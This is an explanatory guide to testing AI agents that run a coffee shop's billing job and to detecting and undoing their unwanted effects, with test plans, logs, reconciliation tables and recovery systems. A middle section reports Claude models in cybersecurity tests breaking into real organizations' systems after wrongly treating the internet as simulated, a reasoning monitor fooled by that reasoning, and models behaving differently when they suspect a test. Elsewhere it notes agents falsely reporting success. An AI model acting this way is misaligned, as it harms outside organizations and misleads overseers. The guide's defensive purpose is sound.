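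SABER provides less evidence about external services, because its network services are simulated and its containers don't reproduce a cloud provider's permission system. It can show that an agent would reset a local database marked as production, but not what would happen to a storage volume hosted by a company like Railway.

### A test plan for the billing job

This plan uses the five customers above, three of whom owe $20. The simulator should handle keys as Stripe does, including deleting them after 24 hours. Every row uses a fresh copy of the starting state.

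| Fault | Expected charges | Expected receipts | What a faulty job does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | Charges the canceled or paid customer |
| The reply to the second charge gets lost | 3 | 3 | Makes 4 charges, or stops after 2 |
| The second charge takes effect 90 seconds late | 3 | 3 | Retries with a new key and makes 4 charges |
| The service receives the second charge twice | 3 | 3 | Omits the key and makes 4 charges |
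| The job crashes after the second charge, and someone reruns it | 3 | 3 | Charges the first two customers again |
| Someone reruns the finished job 25 hours later | 3 | 3 | Relies on expired keys and makes 6 charges |
| The second customer's card has expired | 2 | 2 | Keeps submitting the same card |
| A payment notification arrives twice | 3 | 3 | Sends 4 receipts or adds points twice |
| The mail service accepts no keys, and its reply gets lost | 3 | 3 or 4 | Sends receipts until someone stops it |
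| The service reports success but makes no second charge | 2 | 2 | Marks the customer as paid and raises no alert |

The fourth receipt in the mail test is acceptable only because the owner decided that a duplicate receipt is better than none. Writing down such decisions before the test prevents people from explaining away a bad result afterward.

The owner should repeat the rows about lost, late and duplicated charges in Stripe's sandbox, using a proxy to create the faults, and correct the simulator if its results differ. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written acceptance criteria for each scenario. The shop should also rerun the plan whenever an agent changes the billing code.

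### How many runs are enough

A model can respond differently each time, so one clean run says little about an agent. Suppose an agent causes unwanted effects in 1% of runs. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 tasks earlier, its chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because this is below 5%, 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, though a rate just below 1% remains plausible. A convenient approximation for the highest remaining rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs:

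| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Gupta notes that estimating rare failure rates precisely may take more than 10,000 runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and variations on one task often aren't. In Abrich's audit, different versions of a template nearly always got the same verdict. If 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times, and each task always produces the same result, there are only ten independent observations. Ten clean observations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Running 300 different tasks therefore tells the owner more than running the easiest task 300 times.

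The runs also have to contain the fault being tested. If timeouts affect one run in 100, 300 ordinary runs will include about three, which is too few to judge how the agent handles them. Injecting a timeout into all 300 solves this, but the test then measures the failure rate per timeout instead of per task.

The finished billing job follows the same steps each time, so 300 identical runs would mostly repeat one result. Testing each write with each type of fault is more useful. If each of three customers has a charge, a database row and a receipt, there are nine writes, and five types of fault make 45 tests. Repetition still helps with faults that depend on timing, such as two copies of the job starting together. If the owner wants to know how reliably the agent writes safe code, the agent has to write the job many times, and every version has to go through the same tests.

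### When a test reaches real systems

A test against simulated services can cause the damage it is meant to detect if the agent reaches real ones instead. This happened in four sets of cybersecurity tests of Claude models, all built by the same outside company. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

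Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behavior to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness in pursuing a task. The three incidents it studied closely differed:

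- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clearer signs that they were real, the model mostly behaved the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, although in most reruns it continued.
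- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The test's design contributed too. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could access, and the statement about having no internet was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused the tests and made several changes, which it also requires of outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards:

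- Someone checks the isolation before every evaluation, and the environment by default permits no outside connection except to the model.
- Prompts state which targets and actions the exercise allows.
- Prompts give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access".
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when a target is offline.
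- A monitor ends the run and alerts a person if the agent goes beyond the permitted scope.

Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything, but the precautions are easy and suit the coffee shop's tests. Before each run, the owner can check that a request from the test environment to Stripe's live address fails. The prompt should tell the agent to send payment requests only to the simulator's address. Invented customers should have email addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for examples, so no real person receives a receipt.

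The log of network connections is also more reliable evidence than the agent's account of which environment it was running in. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### What simulation cannot establish

A simulation can show what happens after a late commit, but not how often late commits happen in a real payment service. Without that frequency, the owner can't use a failure rate from the test plan to estimate the number of double charges per year.

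A simulator contains only the behavior its author knows about. If an agent writes both the billing job and the simulator, one misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that wrongly believes Stripe keeps idempotency keys forever will write a job that depends on this and a simulator that keeps them forever, so tests against the simulator won't reveal the mistake. Comparing the simulator with the provider's test mode helps, but a test-mode payment never reaches a bank, so it can't show how real customers' banks will treat a charge or a refund.

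Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Tests can also understate the risk, which is the concern about GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested. A clean test record is therefore a reason to let the billing job charge its first ten real customers, but not all 4,000 at once.

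## Detecting and undoing unwanted effects

Once the billing job charges real customers, some mistakes will get past the tests and checks, and the owner may have little time to find them. Railway erases a deleted volume after 48 hours, and Stripe may delete an idempotency key after 24 hours.

### Keeping a log the agent can't change

The agent's conversation is a poor record of what it did, because a script that sends 4,000 requests may print a single line. The proxy described earlier is a better place for a log, since every request passes through it. Before forwarding a request, the proxy records the intended action, the request and its idempotency key. It adds the reply later, or notes that none came:

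```
action:    gift-box-2026:cust-312
approval:  plan 7f3a, approved by the owner
request:   create payment, customer 312, $20
key:       gift-box-2026:cust-312
sent:      09:14:07
reply:     none, timed out at 09:14:37
charge ID: unknown
```

The action's name in the log comes from the plan the owner approved, so a request that matches no planned action is easy to spot. The log should leave out credentials and card numbers. It should be stored in an account the agent can't write to, or a mistaken deletion could remove the log along with the data.

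A log stored with the agent's own state can also disappear when someone restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that asks a service to create a credential and fails before recording the result. Someone restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the request, so it asks again and gets a second credential. The first still works, but the agent no longer has a record of it.

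If the log and the effect are in the same database, one transaction can save both. He and Yu save a receipt with each order this way, and the agent may treat an order as placed only once it has the receipt. A shop can't include a Stripe charge in its database transaction, so it has to compare its log with Stripe's records afterward.

Public reports suggest that logs help more than automatic recovery features. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 128 reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products. Logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports, and none described outright failure. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and undo features did so in 1 of 15. These figures are not success rates, because most of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks.

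### Comparing 500 intended charges with 503 actual ones

Suppose the gift-box script should have charged 500 customers $20 each, but Stripe lists 503 charges. It would be easy to assume that three people paid twice. Matching every charge to an intended action gives a different picture:

| Result | Intended charges | Charges at Stripe | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One charge, right amount | 494 | 494 | None |
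| One charge, wrong amount | 1 | 1 | Refund the excess or bill the rest |
| Two charges for one action | 3 | 6 | Refund one of each pair |
| No charge | 2 | 0 | Check whether a request is still in flight |
| Charge without an intended action | 0 | 2 | Find out who sent it |
| **Total** | **500** | **503** | |

The totals differ by only three, but there are eight problems. If three more charges had been missing, both totals would have been 500 despite eleven problems.

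The two charges without an intended action might be a phone order the owner entered by hand and a test charge an agent made with a live key. A program that looked up each of the 500 intended charges would miss both, so the comparison has to start from Stripe's full list. That list should include refunded charges, because whatever caused a refunded duplicate may cause another duplicate.

The match should use the identifier that the script attached to each charge, since a customer may also have made another $20 purchase.

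The owner can check emails by comparing the mail service's list of sent messages with the saved email tasks, and database changes by comparing the changed rows with the approved plan. These checks are worth running after the first small batch, at the end of the job, and again the next day to catch any late requests.

### Responding in order

If the comparison shows that an agent or its code is causing damage, the owner should take these steps:

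1. **Stop the agent and everything it started.** Closing the session may leave a script running, a job scheduled or emails waiting in a queue.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** This also stops processes that nobody found. The owner should choose immediate expiry, since a replaced Stripe key can otherwise keep working for days. If the shop's server uses the same key, revoking it also stops legitimate payments, which is a good reason to give each its own.
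3. **Allow for requests still in flight.** Revoking a key may not recall a request that the service has already accepted. In Li's tests, even an hour's wait was sometimes too short.
4. **Establish what happened from the service's records.** Agents often report success after duplicating an effect, so the agent's account is only a lead to check.
5. **Repair the damage.** The owner should write the repairs as a plan, give each one an idempotency key and begin with a small batch.
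6. **Notify the people affected.** The message should explain what happened, what the shop has corrected and what the customer still needs to do. Customers who might act on a mistaken email should hear about it before the repair is finished.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving each action an identifier that affected people can use to dispute it. For example, a customer can quote the identifier from a shop's message and get an answer without seeing the agent's internal logs.

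An agent might help draft the repair plan. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests agents on 50 scenarios in which they must return a damaged computer to a safe state. Training a reward model on people's preferences about recovery improved the results. But the scenarios involve an Ubuntu computer, so they provide little evidence about repairing payments.

### How a hurried repair does more damage

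At 9:14, the charge for customer 312 times out. At 9:20, Stripe's list shows no charge, so the owner charges the customer by hand, without the saved key. The original request takes effect at 9:45, and the customer has paid twice because of the repair. Resending the original request with its saved key would have produced only one charge.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* explains that canceling the order is no safer while it is unknown whether the customer was charged. Canceling without a refund may leave the customer paying for nothing, but an immediate refund may return money the shop never took.

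Stripe's own refunds guard against paying back a charge that never took place, because each one refers to an existing charge. Store credit and bank transfers have no such link, so a safer repair program looks up the original charge and issues the credit only if that charge took place.

The repair can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and failures. If the reply to a store credit request gets lost and someone issues the credit again, the customer receives it twice. One person should therefore be in charge of the repairs, and the log should include them.

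### Restoring a backup and delaying deletion

Restoring a backup returns a database to an earlier state and discards every good change made since. Suppose the coffee shop bills 4,000 customers in the morning, discovers some damaged records and restores the previous night's copy. The charges remain at Stripe, but the shop's database lists all 4,000 customers as unpaid. If the billing job runs again after Stripe has deleted the idempotency keys from the first run, it could charge everyone a second time.

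The owner should therefore keep the jobs switched off until the restored database agrees with Stripe's records. It is often safer to restore the backup as a separate database and copy back only the damaged rows. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, as the agent at PocketOS could. The owner should also practice restoring a backup before one is needed.

With delayed deletion, a service hides an object immediately and erases it later. This makes a mistaken deletion easy to reverse if someone notices in time and the agent can't shorten the delay. A 48-hour delay would not help with a mistake like Anthropic's false police tip, which was discovered only after 72 days.

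### Holding effects and compensating for them

A program can also hold an agent's external requests in a queue until the whole task has passed its checks. If the agent prepares a receipt and the charge then fails, the program discards the receipt instead of sending it. The agent gets only a placeholder reply while a request is queued, so queuing doesn't suit tasks that depend on a real answer. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier can't learn the supplier's response without sending the offer.

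Compensation lets each request take effect immediately and offsets it if a later step fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard method, called a saga, in 1987. It divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. For a gift box, the steps might be:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a box | Release the box |
| 2 | Charge the customer | Refund the charge |
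| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If booking the courier fails, the program refunds the charge and then releases the box. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it released the box first, another customer could buy it before the first customer got a refund.

A saga is weaker than a database transaction. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes that other services can see each effect until the compensation runs, and that some effects can't be compensated at all. When agents run concurrently, undoing one agent's work may also require coordination with another agent that has changed the same data, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

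Ordinary code should work out what to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of actions from a log, without relying on the model to keep track of them, and compensates for the most recent action first.

### GoEX and SagaLLM

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX*, an early proposal for agents, that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. GoEX therefore runs the action first and lets the user keep or undo the result.

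GoEX undoes a request to an external service by sending a second request, which either a developer supplies or a language model writes. It remembers which undo requests worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each operation. One mistake could still be expensive if the operation is a payment. For databases, GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the changes, which guarantees that they can be rolled back but may make other users wait. If an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's credentials. Patil and colleagues report no measurements of how well these methods work.

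*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. Each step takes effect as it runs, and SagaLLM records the step's inputs, result and compensating action. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between steps, so that after a failure it can compensate for the affected steps in reverse order.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding. In one, DeepSeek R1 responded to a 1:00 p.m. traffic alert with a plan that sent a driver to the airport, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's permanent log of completed actions is meant to prevent such errors. But the puzzles involved no live services, so no refund or cancellation could fail. Chang and Geng also give no overall success rate.

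### Atomix and Cordon

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays only the effects that it can't reverse. A short piece of code in front of each tool, called an adapter, classifies the tool's effects. Atomix lets a hotel booking go ahead immediately because it can cancel the booking later, but it holds a confirmation email. Once the task has no more actions to add and all earlier work on the same records has finished, Atomix commits the task, then sends the email and treats the booking as final. If the task fails before that, Atomix cancels the booking and discards the email.

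Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), while the other methods completed 0% to 7%.

A second test separated the two leaders. The researchers ran 500 trials in which a task tried to send an email and then failed, so the email should never have gone out:

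| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restarting from checkpoints | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's result of zero after the researchers adapted them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the email and isn't unique to Atomix. The misclassified email shows that this approach depends heavily on an accurate list of operations.

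Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds all external effects and makes local changes in a separate copy of the files. It is designed to examine a task as a whole, including where the information in each outgoing message came from. If the task passes, Cordon applies the local changes and releases the messages.

In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent caused the unwanted effect every time. Checks modeled on existing defenses prevented it in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon examines, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop other kinds of mistakes.

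They also tested rollback in 15 trials with local files. It took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue afterward every time. Resetting the project with git and removing leftover files worked in 12 of 15. The protection slows tasks down when a person has to approve risky actions. With every request approved, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

### What the systems need from a service

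| System | What it intercepts | When an external effect becomes final | What the service must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | Service requests, database commands, file changes | When the user keeps the result | A working reverse operation |
| SagaLLM | Steps in a plan shared by several agents | When the whole sequence succeeds | A compensating operation for each step |
| Atomix | Tool calls that have an adapter | When the task commits | A compensating operation, unless Atomix holds the effect |
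| Cordon | All supported tool calls | When Cordon releases it | Nothing special before release |

Holding an effect requires the least from the service, but the request can still time out when it is eventually sent. After a crash, Cordon resends a request only if it has evidence that this is safe, such as an idempotency key.

A task may also include two irreversible requests, such as a bank transfer and an email. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the task is half finished. Preventing this would require both services to prepare their actions and then commit them together, which ordinary web APIs and mail servers don't support.

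Services rarely provide machine-readable instructions for undoing an operation. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* surveys 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. One publisher supplied 45% of them, and 47% of the rest had no annotations. The standard annotations also have no field for a compensating action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept a task identifier with each request and be able to reverse everything linked to that identifier.

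None of the 38 current products that Hapuarachchi examined can compensate for what an agent has done at another service. Undo features for local files also have faults. When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own uncommitted work, and Kilo Code's revert feature left sub-agents' changes in place. The coffee shop's owner will therefore have to supply the refund procedure and the email queue.

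### An email, a double charge and a deleted record

Suppose the agent mistakenly emails 4,000 subscribers that their deliveries are canceled. Delaying the email helps only if someone notices the mistake before it goes out. Afterward, the shop can send a correction, but some customers will already have bought coffee elsewhere. The correction should go only to people who were sent the first email, according to the mail service's records, because it would confuse anyone else.

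Refunding a duplicate $20 charge corrects the balance, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee, and the shop may not recover its processing fee. Holding the charge for approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because a duplicate can arise when the approved request is sent. An idempotency key protects against this better than approval does.

Restoring deleted records doesn't correct copies that others made while the records were missing. Suppose an agent deletes 40 subscribers at 9:00, the warehouse downloads the delivery list at 10:00, and the owner restores the records at 11:00. The warehouse still has a list without those customers, so 40 bags of coffee won't go out. The owner also has to find out who read the data while it was wrong and correct their copies.

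The same problem occurs when the repair is a deletion. If an agent publishes a wholesale price by mistake and a café places an order, deleting the price doesn't cancel the order. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this a phantom compensation. The only general protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

### Does undo justify wider permissions?

A reliable undo feature might encourage people to give an agent more access. GoEX openly argues for this, since its purpose is to let agents act with less checking in advance. Users could plausibly become less careful as a result, but none of the four systems' tests measured this.

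The argument for GoEX's approach is strong when an action can be completely undone. For example, an agent that edits files in a disposable copy of a project doesn't need approval for each edit, because the owner can discard the copy. The argument is much weaker for payments and messages, because undoing them leaves some of their consequences in place.

People can also be wrong about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level reversibility scale. When an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 of them, only 75 matched the originals. In experiments with files and databases, they also found that recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since.

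The undo screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026) marks the effects that it can't reverse automatically, so that users don't mistake a partial rollback for a full one. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

Automatic compensation can require broader permissions than the original task. The billing job's key can't issue refunds, so a saga that refunds failed orders needs a key that can. The recovery program should hold that key, keep it inaccessible to the agent, and refund only charges recorded in the log. The owner should widen the agent's permissions only after someone has practiced the undo and confirmed that it also reverses the consequences for other people.
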